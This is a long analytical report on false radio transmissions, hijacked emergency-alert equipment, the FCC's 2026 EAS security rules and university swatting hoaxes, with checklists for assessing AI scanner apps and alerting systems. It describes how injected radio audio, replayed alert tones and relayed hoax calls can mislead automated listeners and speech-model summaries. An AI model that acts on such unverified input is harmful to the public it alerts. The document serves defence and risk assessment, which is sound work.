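Under their manual, controllers had to report malicious transmissions and use their best judgement where no procedure applied. An interviewee told AirlineRatings that he wanted a way to authenticate a suspected hoax call, but added, "I don't know how they do that."

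Aviation's good record is probably due largely to its users talking to one another. A pilot can question a strange instruction, and a controller can watch what the aircraft does next. Scanner apps can't question a transmission, so aviation's record is little evidence of how well they would handle a spoofed one.

*Coast Guard raises awareness of hoaxes amid false distress calls* (Zilnicki, 2026) reports that the US Coast Guard's Great Lakes district received 187 false distress calls between January and July 2026, of which it had confirmed three as hoaxes. Misunderstandings, accidental transmissions and outdated information can also cause false calls. Some of the other 184 may still have been deliberate, since confirming a hoax requires establishing what the caller knew.

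The Maritime Executive's *Great Lakes Boaters Risk Prison or Fines Due to Hoax Distress Calls* nevertheless described a "rise of hoax distress calls" that was diverting rescue crews. Three confirmed cases are too few to show a rise. The 187 calls are a better measure of wasted effort, because a crew has to search whether or not the caller meant to deceive, but they are a poor measure of radio spoofing. The warning also covers hoaxes by phone and on social media.

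### How people found out, and how long it took

A false message can be recognised in a moment, but dealing with its sender can take years. The fastest clues came from the conversation on the channel. In Melbourne, the sender of a supposed emergency call went quiet when crews answered. In Huntington Beach, California, an intruder whom police called "the phantom" had broken in on the channel two or three times a month for five years, sometimes pretending to be an officer under attack. Staff at first hurried to check on their patrol units, but a lieutenant told the Los Angeles Times that they were later instructed to "completely ignore him".

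Ignoring a familiar hoaxer saves time, but a real officer in trouble might sound enough like him to be ignored too. This practice also depends on people who have heard the voice many times, while a newly installed speech model would have only the words to go on.

Other hoaxes were discovered only after someone went to look. Near Fresno, this took hours. In New York, the officer who answered the false call for help saw a man speaking into a radio, and the man admitted making the call. In Surry County, no real crew went to the house, so nobody made the usual physical check. Neither ARRL nor In Compliance Magazine explains how the county discovered the deception.

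The time needed to find a sender has varied even more:

- In Colorado, agents located the cloned radio two days after the state complained.
- In the Utica case, police made an arrest eight days after a communications contractor heard the threats during routine monitoring.
- In Southern California, Orange County officials logged 133 broadcasts of one man's recorded protest in just over a month, then stopped counting. Investigators arrested him after they watched him transmit.
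- In Norwich, about five years passed between the start of the inquiry and the traffic stop.

These intervals are a problem for any system that publishes quickly. Blotter, the public incident map, can turn a dispatch call into a pin in about two minutes, long before a search like the one near Fresno could finish. If an operator relies on police to expose a hoax, the correction will usually come after the alert. An unanswered reply, a unit that isn't on duty or a dispatcher's open doubt might come in time, but an app can use these clues only if it waits for them. Direction finding and voice analysis can add evidence, but they need equipment or recordings that an app may lack.

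Outside listeners sometimes help detect intrusions. The FCC first learned of one New York intrusion from a post on Twitter, according to ARRL. An app could benefit in the same way if its users can easily report suspicious transmissions and someone reads the reports.

### How much the cases prove

The cases show that false transmissions recur and that responders sometimes act on them. They span more than 25 years and include police, fire, aviation and maritime services. They also extend beyond the United States, Britain and Australia. *Illegal transmission on Police channels*, a notice from New Zealand's regulator, Radio Spectrum Management, reports a guilty plea from a man who deliberately disrupted police radio in Mosgiel. The evacuation in Brea and the search near Fresno are the strongest evidence of harm, since in both places trained people with good reason to be careful acted on a voice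 alone.

These cases can't show how often such transmissions occur. A case becomes public when somebody notices the transmission, complains and finds a sender worth charging or fining, and each of those steps varies from place to place. Orange County's decision to stop counting shows that even a careful log can be incomplete.

The total number of genuine transmissions is also missing. For scale, users of Connecticut's statewide system pressed the talk button about 107 million times in 2024, according to the Project 25 Technology Interest Group, so a hundred false messages there would have been roughly one in a million. A more useful figure for an alerting system would be the share of "shots fired" messages that are false, but none of these sources gives it.

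The danger has arguably shrunk. Several of the worst cases are old, and many agencies have since moved to digital or encrypted systems that make casual intrusion harder. Officials in Cambria County expected their next radio system to prevent a repeat. Officials in Southern California were less hopeful in 2000, predicting only temporary relief.

An expert quoted by TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, also said that digital radio was harder and more expensive to break into, but not impossible. The 2025 arrest in Utica and the Norwich case suggest that the problem persists. Intrusion is probably rarer on a well-run system that authenticates its radios, but nobody has published before-and-after counts showing how much rarer.

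None of the accounts of these false voice messages describes an app or other automated system publishing one. Most of the police cases predate AI scanner apps, and nothing in the later cases suggests that the sender was targeting such an app. Several of the senders whom authorities identified were repeat offenders, and some were already known to the FCC or the police. A history of local intrusions is therefore more useful to an assessor than a national total. The agency that runs the channel is a good place to ask, because its dispatchers may remember intrusions that never made the news.

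### The channel inventory

CISA advises radio operators to keep a current list of everything on their networks and establish what normal activity looks like so they can spot anything unusual. The operator of an automated alerting system needs a similar list, with one entry for each channel the system monitors. Most of the facts have to come from the agency that runs the radio system, because the operator can't get them from a feed's label or the app's own recordings. If the agency declines to answer, the operator should enter "unknown", and the system should assume that anyone might transmit on the channel.

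An agency also needs a record of its own radios to rule them out as the source of a transmission. During a series of threatening broadcasts in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a county police spokesman said the messages did not come from radios the county owned or maintained, TribLive reported.

The example entries below describe an imaginary county fire channel.

| Item | What to record | Example entry |
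|---|---|---|
| Owner | The agency responsible and a contact who answers at all hours | County fire dispatch; duty supervisor |
| Type of radio | Analogue, digital trunked or encrypted, and whether the protection is always on | Analogue, no encryption |
| Authorised speakers | Every agency with radios on the channel, including neighbours and contractors | Dispatch, six fire companies, one ambulance contractor |
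| Proof of sender | What the operator can check about a transmission | None beyond voice and call sign |
| Missing radios | How the agency learns of a lost radio and shuts it out | Monthly count; no way to block a lost radio |
| Path to the system | Each person or company that handles the audio, and what information drops out | Volunteer feed that mixes two channels; no radio numbers |
| Clock | The time standard at each stage and any known delay | Agency on local time, feed on universal time |
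| History | Past intrusions, interference and drills, with causes where known | One unexplained false call in 2024; two drills a year |
| Normal traffic | Usual hours, units and message types | Mostly medical calls; shootings go out on the police channel |
| Permitted use | The most serious alert this channel may trigger on its own | Road closures and small fires only |

Each entry also needs a date and the name of the person who confirmed it. A new radio system, a change of feed volunteer or a report of a stolen radio should prompt another check, because each can change who is able to speak on the channel.

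## Securing systems that act on warning tones

The false messages on police radio worked by convincing people, but some receivers act automatically whenever the right signal arrives. They sound a siren, brake a train or interrupt a television programme with no speech model or person in between. These machines are the clearest precedent for AI that listens to open channels. Outsiders have exploited them for more than a decade, broadcasters have set them off by accident, and the FCC has now written security rules for some of them.

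Some intruders broke into the alert equipment, while others replaced a station's programme without touching the alert equipment. In several cases nobody broke into anything, because a signal or a recording was enough. A strong password can stop a break-in, but it doesn't protect a receiver that accepts signals from anyone.

### Break-ins at alert equipment

On 11 February 2013, viewers of KRTV, a television station in Great Falls, Montana, received an emergency alert warning that the dead were rising from their graves. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman recalled that viewers in several states had seen what looked like a real alert. It looked real because real alert equipment had produced it. The intruders had reached the devices over the internet and logged in with factory-set passwords that the stations had never changed, so the equipment could not distinguish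 them from station staff.

The FCC cites a similar break-in at a cable system in Jefferson County, Washington, where subscribers received false alerts about a "radiological hazard". There too, the intruders got into alert equipment connected to the internet.

This kind of break-in is especially dangerous in legacy EAS because the hijacked device can produce properly coded tones that other stations may relay. In 2013 the intruders seem to have entered the stations' equipment separately, so the alert probably did not spread across several states through a chain of relays. A relay did occur the next day without an intruder, when a radio show in La Crosse, Wisconsin, played a recording of the zombie alert as a news item and its tones set off a local television station's alert equipment.

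### A recording that set off other operators

A larger accident of the same kind happened on 24 October 2014, when the *Bobby Bones Show*, a syndicated US radio programme, played a recording of alert tones from the 2011 national test. The host was complaining about an emergency test that had interrupted a televised baseball game. The tones included the code for a national emergency, which stations have to relay at once. Equipment at other operators detected and relayed the code, and pay-television customers in several states saw a false national alert.

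This incident was a replay, although nobody meant to deceive the equipment. Some receivers acted on national alerts without comparing the date with the clock. The recording's time stamp was about three years old, so a receiver that made this comparison could have ignored it. The check is simple, but it would not catch a false alert with a current date.

In May 2015 the show's owner, iHeartMedia, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's investigation and to follow a three-year compliance plan. Misuse of the tones has continued. In January 2025, Pillsbury reported that a multinational media company had agreed to a six-figure settlement over such misuse.

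### Sirens and trains that obeyed a radio signal

Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens went off. They sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half, until crews shut the system down, and residents made thousands of calls to 911. City officials first called it a hack, then explained that someone had triggered the sirens with a radio signal and had not broken into the city's computers. The sirens were controlled by radio, and anyone who sent the correct signal could set them off. The city said it added encryption before putting the system back into service.

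On 25 and 26 August 2023, someone stopped about 20 trains in Poland, most of them near the north-western city of Szczecin, by sending the railway's emergency stop signal by radio. Trains in range brake automatically when they receive the signal, and the system could not check who had sent it. The sender also broadcast the Russian national anthem, which led to suspicion of Russian involvement, but the police soon arrested two Polish citizens. The railway said passengers had not been in danger.

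The stop signal on Polish trains had no identity check, for safety reasons. A railway worker who sees an obstruction needs every nearby train to stop immediately, and checking the worker's identity first could delay the stop too long. The delays caused by a false stop are less serious than the deaths a missed stop can cause. Siren designers face a similar choice, but false alarms may also teach people to ignore later ones. Encryption or authentication can reduce the risk of false signals without requiring a person to approve each message, but every legitimate sender then needs working keys, even during a disaster.

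A scanner app that follows an analogue police channel is vulnerable in much the same way as the Dallas sirens, because a stranger's transmission can set it off even if its own servers are secure. Unlike a siren, which responds only to one exact signal, an AI listener may respond to a shooting report in many different wordings, but it can also check the report against other radio traffic.

### Hijacked programme feeds in November 2025

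Intruders took over the audio of two US radio stations within three days, according to the trade blog Media Confidential (2025). The stations were WRIQ, a public station serving Richmond, Virginia, and KFNC, a sports station serving Houston. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* reported that the intrusion interrupted KFNC's live coverage of a National Football League game on 23 November. Listeners heard emergency tones and a racist song.

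The intruders got into the studio-transmitter link, which carries the programme from the studio to a distant transmitter, and substituted their own sound, so they did not need the stations' alert equipment. The Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) describes the tones as "actual or simulated". The difference matters because a properly coded alert could trigger any station that monitors the victim, while an imitation may frighten listeners without triggering anything. The FCC's account of the attacks does not mention any station relaying the alerts.

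Media Confidential reported that both stations were running on backup systems at the time. A power outage had damaged KFNC's transmission equipment the day before, and the station had switched to its backup transmitter site. At WRIQ, equipment detected silence and automatically switched to a backup audio source, which put the intruder's audio on the air. Backup equipment is easy to neglect because nobody hears it on a normal day, and an operator who secures only the main path may not discover the gap until an outage. The same risk applies to a scanner app that switches to a second audio stream when the first one fails.

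Attacks continued into 2026, according to the FCC. Radio World's *GatesAir Never Expose Transmitters to the Public Internet* reported that intruders had altered the text that WKXM in Winfield, Alabama, sends to listeners' radio displays. It also reported that a transmitter manufacturer had warned of several confirmed intrusions within a day, though it was unclear whether the Alabama case was one of them.

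| Case | What the sender controlled | Why the equipment obeyed | Relay by other equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie alert, 2013 | Stations' alert equipment | The intruders had valid passwords | Yes, in Wisconsin, after a radio show replayed the alert |
| *Bobby Bones Show*, 2014 | Only the show's own programme | The recording contained genuine alert codes, and some receivers did not check the date | Yes, in several states |
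| Dallas sirens, 2017 | A radio transmitter | The correct signal was all the sirens required | Not applicable: the signal went to the sirens directly |
| Polish trains, 2023 | A radio transmitter | Trains brake on the emergency signal, whoever sends it | Not applicable: the signal went to the trains directly |
| KFNC and WRIQ, 2025 | The link from studio to transmitter | The transmitter broadcast whatever the link delivered | None reported |

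### The date of the FCC's warning

The FCC responded to the hijackings with a public notice, DA 25-996, that urged broadcasters to secure their equipment. Sources disagree on its date. The FCC's June 2026 order gives 23 November 2025, a Sunday and the day of the Houston hijacking that the notice cites. The Desk (2025) says the notice came out on a Tuesday, which would be 25 November. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks* (2026) gives 26 November, a Wednesday, and KSL's Reuters report, *FCC says hackers hijack radio gear to send fake alerts, obscenities*, also says Wednesday.

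The 26th is the most likely date, since a law firm and a news agency agree on it and it leaves time for the FCC to learn of the Houston attack. The exact date does not affect anyone's legal duties, because the notice was only advisory.

### The duties in the June 2026 order

On 25 June 2026 the FCC turned part of that advice into rules. The order, as published in the Federal Register (2026), applies to EAS participants, meaning all the operators that carry EAS alerts, including satellite services. It imposes three duties:

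- **Passwords.** A station must change every default password before it uses the equipment on air, and change any password it has reason to think someone has compromised. Passwords need at least 15 characters, must not use dictionary words and must not be reused elsewhere. A station may instead use another method of reasonable strength, such as one-time codes or a cryptographic key.
- **Patching.** A station must install the manufacturer's security updates promptly. It may test them first if the testing also starts promptly and does not drag on beyond normal industry practice.
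- **Network separation.** A firewall or a comparable barrier must limit remote management to authorised people and devices.

The duties cover the alert equipment, the studio-transmitter link, and any remotely managed equipment that routes, processes or inserts programme content. NCTA, a cable industry association, wanted to limit the duties to alert equipment. That would have left out the equipment that intruders used in Houston and Richmond, so the broader scope is well justified. The duties do not cover official alerts on mobile phones, because the FCC knew of no successful attack on that system. They also do not cover scanner apps or city sirens, which are not EAS participants.

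Two figures in the order suggest how common the weaknesses were. In the national test of October 2023, about 23% of alert devices ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates. REC Networks, a group that advocates for small stations, had also found 730 servers that exposed an alert device's login page to anyone on the internet.

The figure of 730 comes from comments that REC Networks filed in December 2022, so it may be well out of date. It covers only one manufacturer's product, and a strong password may still keep strangers out of a server whose login page is visible. If each server belonged to a different operator, those operators would make up about 3% of the 25,800 that the FCC counts. But stations relay one another's alerts, so one badly protected station can affect many others.

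The rules set an effective date of 29 September 2026, 60 days after publication, so stations should treat them as in force. *FCC Cybersecurity Reminder* (Baich, 2026) and Lerman Senter's *New EAS Security Rules Take Effect Soon* give the same date, but both were written before it, so neither rules out a later waiver or stay. A station that claims to be exempt should be able to produce the document granting the exemption.

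### Rules, outreach and the objections of small stations

The FCC had tried for years to persuade stations to improve their security. It emailed them about security updates in April 2020, issued warnings in August 2022 and November 2025, and held a workshop on 14 May 2026, which *FCC Cybersecurity Workshop for Broadcasters* summarises. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Cybersecurity Requirements for Broadcasters and MVPDs* (2016) describes a much earlier proposal to require stations to certify each year that they followed four security practices.

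The National Association of Broadcasters still preferred outreach, arguing that if the FCC knew which stations had outdated equipment, it could contact them rather than impose an expensive new rule on all of the at least 27,000 EAS participants. Shawn Merdinger, a security researcher, also wanted someone at the FCC to trace each exposed device to its owner and contact them.

The FCC answered that it could not inspect thousands of stations one by one and had no guarantee of finding every vulnerable one. Years of general warnings had not stopped the attacks. These are good reasons not to rely on outreach alone, but the FCC could still contact the owners of exposed devices while enforcing the rules. REC Networks had already found 730 exposed login pages, and contacting the owners of a few hundred devices is a much smaller job than inspecting the whole industry.

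Small stations objected mainly to the cost and expertise required. Native Public Media said its member stations had neither the resources nor the expertise to handle security properly. Prometheus Radio Project, which supports low-power community stations, backed good security practice for everyone but called compliance "onerous" for small and rural broadcasters. It asked the FCC to help stations directly and to put more of the burden on manufacturers.

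Much of this criticism was aimed at a broader 2022 proposal that would have required each station to write a full security plan and certify it every year. The FCC dropped the plan, the certification and a duty to report break-ins, along with proposed requirements to use multi-factor login, replace obsolete equipment and erase old devices before disposal. The FCC noted that nobody specifically opposed prompt patching or network separation. It refused to exempt small stations, reasoning that weak protection makes them attractive targets.

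The cost estimate is less convincing than the case for the duties themselves. The FCC assumed that each operator would spend ten hours a year on them:

25,800 operators × 10 hours × $65 an hour × 1.07 for inflation × 1.46 for benefits ≈ $26.2 million a year

The FCC's estimate works out to about $1,000 per operator. The FCC calls this very conservative because many stations already do the work. But the estimate assumes ten hours of work, the same as the FCC's 2022 figure for preparing the security plans, which National Public Radio said was too low by a factor of ten or more. The new duties are simpler, so ten hours may well be enough on average, but a station that has to hire a contractor to install a firewall could still face a large bill. The FCC also says that preventing a 0.00009% disruption of the US economy would cover the cost. Almost any security measure looks cheap next to the whole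 economy, though, and the comparison doesn't show how much disruption the rules would prevent.

Enforcement may matter more than cost. Aaron Read, who commented on the 2022 proposal, said some station owners were unaware of the risks and others did not care, "gambling that the FCC will never actually enforce any rules against them". The new rules require no reports or records, which saves small stations work, but the FCC will not routinely learn who has complied. An assessor has to inspect a station's equipment because there is no compliance certificate to request.

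### What the duties leave open

The three duties address the weaknesses behind the Montana and Jefferson County alerts. They would probably also have prevented the takeovers in Houston and Richmond if the stations had applied them to their backup equipment. Nexstar Media, a large television company, told the FCC that basic measures like these could easily have prevented such incidents.

Password requirements would not have prevented the 2014 relays. The show's owner was broadcasting its own programme over its own equipment, and the operators that relayed the alert would have done so however strong their passwords were. Nor would the requirements have helped in Dallas or Poland, even if they had applied to sirens and trains, because the senders never had to log in. In these cases the receiver needs some way to check the message itself, which is the purpose of the FCC's separate proposal to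 have stations authenticate alerts before transmitting them.

Abolishing the tones would also close this gap, and NCTA asked the FCC to phase out legacy EAS. The commission refused because broadcast relays can keep working when a disaster cuts off internet and mobile service. Until alerts are authenticated, a station can reduce the risk by checking each alert's date and area and by keeping recorded tones out of its programmes, but it can't be sure that a current, correctly coded alert is genuine.

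### Checklist for an operator

The list below combines duties the FCC imposes with checks based on recorded incidents. It is for broadcasters, but most items apply to any automated alerting system that receives audio over a network. An operator should run the tests on equipment disconnected from the transmitter and the public network, so that no test tone can set off another station.

Some items go beyond the June 2026 order. The 24-hour reporting deadline predates the order and is described in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Highlights Best Practices* (2026). The same notice recommends confirming that updates have been installed, reviewing the security of outside suppliers, and preserving logs after an attack. The advice on second-hand equipment follows a warning from the manufacturer Digital Alert Systems that used alert devices can arrive with old software and the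 previous owner's settings.

| Item | What to confirm | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment list | The list includes every device that can put sound on the air, with backup sites and standby links | An engineer finds a device that is missing from the list, or nobody knows who maintains the backup site |
| Passwords | Each device has its own strong password or a stronger form of login | A factory password still works, one password opens several devices, or staff share an account |
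| Updates | The version on each device matches the manufacturer's current secure release | The record says "updated" but the device shows an old version, or the manufacturer no longer supports it |
| Network separation | Only authorised people and devices can reach the management pages | A login page opens from an ordinary outside connection |
| Remote access | Each account belongs to a current employee or contractor who needs it | A former employee's account still works, or a supplier can connect without the station knowing |
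| Backup audio | The station secures its standby feeds as well as the main one, and someone listens after every automatic switch | The standby feed has gone unchecked for months, or a switch to it raises no alarm |
| Programme monitoring | Someone compares the sound on air with the sound leaving the studio | Staff first hear of a hijacking from listeners or social media |
| Relay settings | In an isolated test, the equipment rejects alerts that are out of date or meant for another area | An old recording triggers a relay |
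| Recorded tones | Producers check news clips, advertisements and archive material for alert tones before broadcast | Real tones turn up in a sound library or a finished programme |
| Second-hand equipment | Staff erase old settings and update the software before connecting the device | The device still shows another station's name, accounts or monitoring sources |
| Logs | Devices record logins and changes to settings, and a named person reviews them | The log has gaps, the clock is wrong, or nobody can explain a late-night login |
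| Emergency shutdown | Someone on duty at all hours can cut a hijacked feed and restore a trusted one | The only person who knows how is unreachable, or the procedure relies on the link that the intruder controls |
| Reporting | Staff know that they must tell the FCC about unauthorised alert codes or attention signals within 24 hours | Nobody knows whom to contact, or a restart erases the evidence before anyone copies it |
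| Signals that trigger action directly | For a siren or similar receiver, the supplier can demonstrate what it checks besides the signal itself | A copy of an earlier signal works in an isolated test, or the supplier's only answer is that the signal is secret |

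## Handling emergency calls that may be fabricated

A swatter needs only a telephone to make a false report. Dispatchers, officers and universities who believe the report pass it on in good faith. Their messages are authentic even though the report is false, so checking who sent them does not expose the hoax.

### From a phone call to a campus alert

On 21 August 2025, Villanova University, near Philadelphia, was holding an outdoor Mass for new students. At 4:33 p.m., the county's emergency centre received a call about a man with a rifle on campus, according to FOX 13 News' *Villanova active shooter hoax*. The university texted an active-shooter warning at 4:34, according to Campus Alert Archive, a website that collects such messages. If both times are right, nobody had more than about a minute to check the report before the alert went out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from scanner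 recordings that police were also broadcasting a warning about an automatic rifle, and that within minutes officers were searching for a tall white man near the law school.

More calls followed, some with sounds like gunfire in the background. A caller at 5:06 reported a gunshot wound, and someone on police radio identified a victim who had not been shot. Shortly after 5:30, the district attorney said on television, "We believe there is a shooter who's in one of these buildings," according to PhillyVoice. He confirmed the hoax just after 6:15, about an hour and 40 minutes after the first call.

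By 5:45, software looking for a second source could have found several: more phone calls, police radio, the university's text and a statement from the county's chief prosecutor. None of them should have counted as corroboration. A second source is independent only if it would have reported a gunman even without the hoaxers' calls, and none of these would have. An officer's radio report would be corroboration if he said he could see a gunman, but not if he was repeating what the dispatcher told him.

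The wording of a message can hide the difference between a sound heard on a call and an actual gunshot. When a caller reported a shooter in the library of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, dispatchers noted "Two gunshots fired during the call", according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. The call-taker could only have known that the phone line carried two sounds like gunshots. Once such a note goes out by radio, a scanner app's speech model can transcribe every word correctly and still produce a false report of gunfire.

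Summaries could make fabricated calls harder to recognize. A language model that has to fit an incident into one short sentence may well drop "the caller says", the words that show the incident is unconfirmed. An automated alerting system should store who observed an event separately from who repeated it, and an assessor can test whether the alert keeps that distinction from the transcript.

The Clery Act, a US law from 1990, requires universities to give timely warnings and emergency notifications, though federal regulations set no time limit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). At that time, 12 to 15 senior administrators at the University of Pennsylvania held a conference call to decide whether an event was a threat. A similar discussion might have stopped Villanova's alert, but it would have delayed the warning in a real shooting. For a scanner app, a campus alert shows that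 the university took a report seriously, but the university may have relied on the same phone call.

### The university hoaxes of August 2025

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that shares threat information with public agencies, attributes the Villanova and Chattanooga calls to an online group called Purgatory. Its analysts judged the group "very likely" to have made false reports about at least 10 US universities between 21 and 25 August. They also noted press reports of two more cases with the same features, which may explain why WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear* (2025) gives a total of at least 12 campuses.

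Police found no threat at any of the 10, but nearly all the calls reportedly led to lockdowns and panic. Two people suffered minor injuries while leaving the University of South Carolina's library, according to the Associated Press' *University of South Carolina issues all clear after unconfirmed reports* (2025).

On 30 April 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges, still unproven, against a juvenile and self-described member of Purgatory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"*, the defendant picked the institutions at random and had no connection with them. If so, a university could not have predicted its risk from local grudges. Juvenile case records are confidential by law, so the public may never learn how the calls were made.

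Alan Filion, a Californian, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, most of them when he was 16, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. His targets included schools, religious institutions, officials and private individuals. Police Magazine (2025) reported that in some cases officers entered with weapons drawn and detained people. Filion pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats. On 11 February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to a U.S. Department of Justice case page (2025).

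Swatting has also led to deaths. In 2020, police responding to a false report of a murder arrived with guns drawn at the home of a 60-year-old man in Tennessee, who then died of a heart attack. PolitiFact says the people behind the false report wanted him to give up his Twitter handle.

The broadest count of swatting comes from a survey by APCO International, an association for people who work in emergency communications, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance (PSTA), which shares information about threats to public-safety agencies. APCO and PSTA's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives results from 766 respondents, who answered between December 2025 and January 2026:

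| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 8% |
| 1 to 5 | 473 | 62% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 13% |
| More than 10 | 68 | 9% |
| Unable to count | 60 | 8% |

About 84% of respondents had dealt with at least one swatting incident. That probably overstates how common swatting is, because people who have handled a hoax have more reason to answer the survey. Respondents were also individual members and industry contacts, so several may work at the same centre. Inconsistent record-keeping has the opposite effect, since some centres log swatting as a "false alarm" or as misuse of the emergency line. The survey is good evidence that swatting is routine, but much weaker evidence of its national rate.

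### Synthetic voices and recorded gunfire

Public claims that swatters use AI voices are common, but the evidence for them varies widely. It helps to ask whether the voice in each case was synthetic, whether AI produced it, and how anyone knows.

There is good reason to think the voice in Filion's case was synthetic. Vice reviewed recordings of calls by a swatter known as "Torswats" and found that the panicked man's voice sounded artificial and very similar from call to call. Vice could not tell whether the caller had used an AI tool or some other speech program. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, lists "Torswats" among Filion's aliases. The case is a fair example of computer-generated speech in swatting, but not of proven AI use.

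The evidence for AI in the 2025 university calls is weaker. The news outlet The Post Millennial makes the claim in a headline, *Swatting-for-hire cybercriminal group Purgatory linked to AI-enhanced swatting calls targeting universities*. Neither the Center for Internet Security's account nor the announcement of charges mentions AI. The Center describes gunshot sounds on several of the calls, which a caller could produce by playing a recording, without AI.

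APCO and PSTA report 262 instances in which call-takers encountered AI-generated voices. The call-takers judged this by ear, from a robotic tone, a flat cadence or odd phrasing. A person reading from a script over a bad line could sound much the same, so some of the 262 may have been human. A convincing synthetic voice would have none of these features, so call-takers would not have reported it. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the survey. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to calls or respondents.

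The same report mentions a March 2026 call in which someone using what it calls an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 and threatened to detonate a bomb. It cites a suspicious activity report from a regional intelligence centre but doesn't say how anyone identified the voice as AI. APCO and PSTA also describe synthetic audio as part of "a major, dangerous shift" in swatting. They may be right, but they ran their survey only once and acknowledge that it cannot measure change over time. The FBI's August 2026 public notice on swatting doesn't mention AI voices.

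APCO and PSTA consider background recordings "far more dangerous" than synthetic voices. That seems plausible, because a suspicious voice gives the call-taker something to question, while gunfire and screaming are a reason to send help without asking more. The sounds don't always work, though. According to GPAHE, a group that monitors extremism, a member of Purgatory tried to provoke armed responses in Michigan after the first university calls, sometimes using the sound of a shotgun, but the police there realised the calls were false.

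Whether a caller's voice is synthetic may matter less to a call centre than it first seems. A hoaxer using their own voice can trigger the same response as one using a synthetic voice. A synthetic voice doesn't prove that a call is a hoax either, because some people with speech disabilities use devices that speak for them. Software that detects synthetic speech also makes mistakes, so a centre that hung up on every flagged voice would eventually hang up on someone in danger.

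### The call-taker's dilemma

Someone may die if a call-taker doubts a true report, but believing a false one sends armed police to people who have no idea why the police are there. APCO and PSTA say that call-takers must treat every report as valid until they have definitive proof of a hoax, so in practice most doubtful calls still get a response.

Some simple arithmetic shows why that rule is hard to escape. Let p be the probability that a call is genuine, M the harm of failing to respond to a genuine call, and F the harm of responding to a false one. Sending help does less expected harm than staying away when

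p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that missing a real shooting is 50 times as bad as responding to a hoax. Sending someone is then justified if the probability that the call is real is above 1/51, or about 2%, so a call-taker who was 95% sure that the call was a hoax should still send someone. Nobody has measured either harm, and responding to a hoax is much more harmful at a home where a frightened resident may own a gun. But for any plausible values, suspicion alone will rarely justify doing nothing.

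This is also why better questioning has a limited effect on whether police come. Even if a dispatcher raises doubts about a call, "there is still local law enforcement that is running to that school," an interviewee told ABC News. The more promising approach is to reduce F by changing what officers know and how they behave when they arrive.

### Follow-up questions

APCO and PSTA advise call-takers to press for precise physical details of the place and the people involved, since a remote hoaxer who relies on information gathered in advance may contradict himself. There is some evidence that this works. During a wave of hoaxes in 2023, dispatchers at the local 911 centre for one Nebraska school were immediately suspicious because callers gave details of a classroom and a teacher that didn't exist, according to WUWM (2023). This questioning works only if the call-taker knows the building or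 can quickly reach someone who does.

The FBI notice lists other signs of a hoax and says to weigh them in context, not one at a time. It addresses the general public, so a call centre would have to adapt the list. Each sign also has innocent explanations:

| Sign | Why it raises doubt | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only one person reports the emergency | A shooting in a busy place usually prompts many calls | Violence in a home may have one witness, and the Villanova hoax involved several calls |
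| The call comes in on a non-emergency line | Some hoaxers cannot dial the local 911 centre directly | A frightened person may call whichever number is at hand |
| Answers are vague or change | The caller may not be able to see the place | Injury, shock and hiding also make people vague |
| The caller mispronounces local names | The caller may never have been there | So do visitors, new residents and people speaking a second language |
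| The caller is calm or seems to be reading | The tone doesn't fit the story | People in shock can sound calm, and a hoaxer can act or play a recording of distress |

The 2023 callers also reportedly had foreign accents. A foreign accent is a poor warning sign to build into a procedure, let alone software, because it would cast doubt on every genuine caller who has one.

### Calling back and checking with someone on site

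Calling back the number on the screen tests whether the caller answers, but this check often fails. In the APCO and PSTA survey, 549 respondents named false caller ID as a barrier to verification, and a number with no physical line behind it defeats this kind of call-back, according to the report. Caller ID authentication can help expose a false number, but a hoaxer can also make a false report from a real number.

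Calling the reported location is more useful. APCO and PSTA recommend that centres arrange contacts in advance with schools and corporate security managers, so that someone on site can describe what is happening before a heavily armed team goes in. A contact in the front office may not know about a shooting in another building, so "I haven't heard anything" is only a reason for caution. A direct observation, such as "I am standing in the library and it is quiet", is much stronger evidence. Private homes, which the report says are the most frequent targets, seldom have such a contact, and if a violent person is in the house, a call from the police may put the victim at greater risk.

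Records of past incidents can help call centres recognise a possible hoax. In February 2026, a caller told a law enforcement agency that he had just shot his wife. The address belonged to an employee of an online gaming company who had been swatted before, and a department in another state had received a similar call from the same number. A centre that could see both facts could have warned the deputies that the call might be a hoax. It should still have sent them, because a family that has suffered a hoax can also have a real emergency.

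Warnings from outside can also help. The Center for Internet Security says its analysts sometimes observed the 2025 calls as they happened and alerted law enforcement, and that shared information helped an entertainment company avoid evacuating its venues. The Center has an interest in saying so, since it sells memberships that include such warnings. But it makes sense that they would help, because callers reused the same script, and a second centre can recognise it only if it hears about the first call in time. Such sharing is patchy. In the survey, 277 respondents said no central authority or outside agency tracked their centre's swatting data, and 445 wanted a national database.

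### Scaling the response

A hoaxer wants to combine two decisions, whether to send officers and how much force they should expect to use. A scaled response separates them. The dispatcher can send officers at once while the call-taker keeps checking. APCO and PSTA say the call-taker's first assessment affects whether officers arrive with weapons drawn or approach with caution. The dispatcher therefore needs to pass on any doubts along with the address, such as that only one person has called or that nobody on site has confirmed the report.

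If the report is true, officers who pause outside as a precaution may reach someone inside too late to help. Scaling the response is therefore easier to defend for a single unsupported call about a quiet house than for several calls reporting gunfire at a school, which is the situation the 2025 hoaxers imitated.

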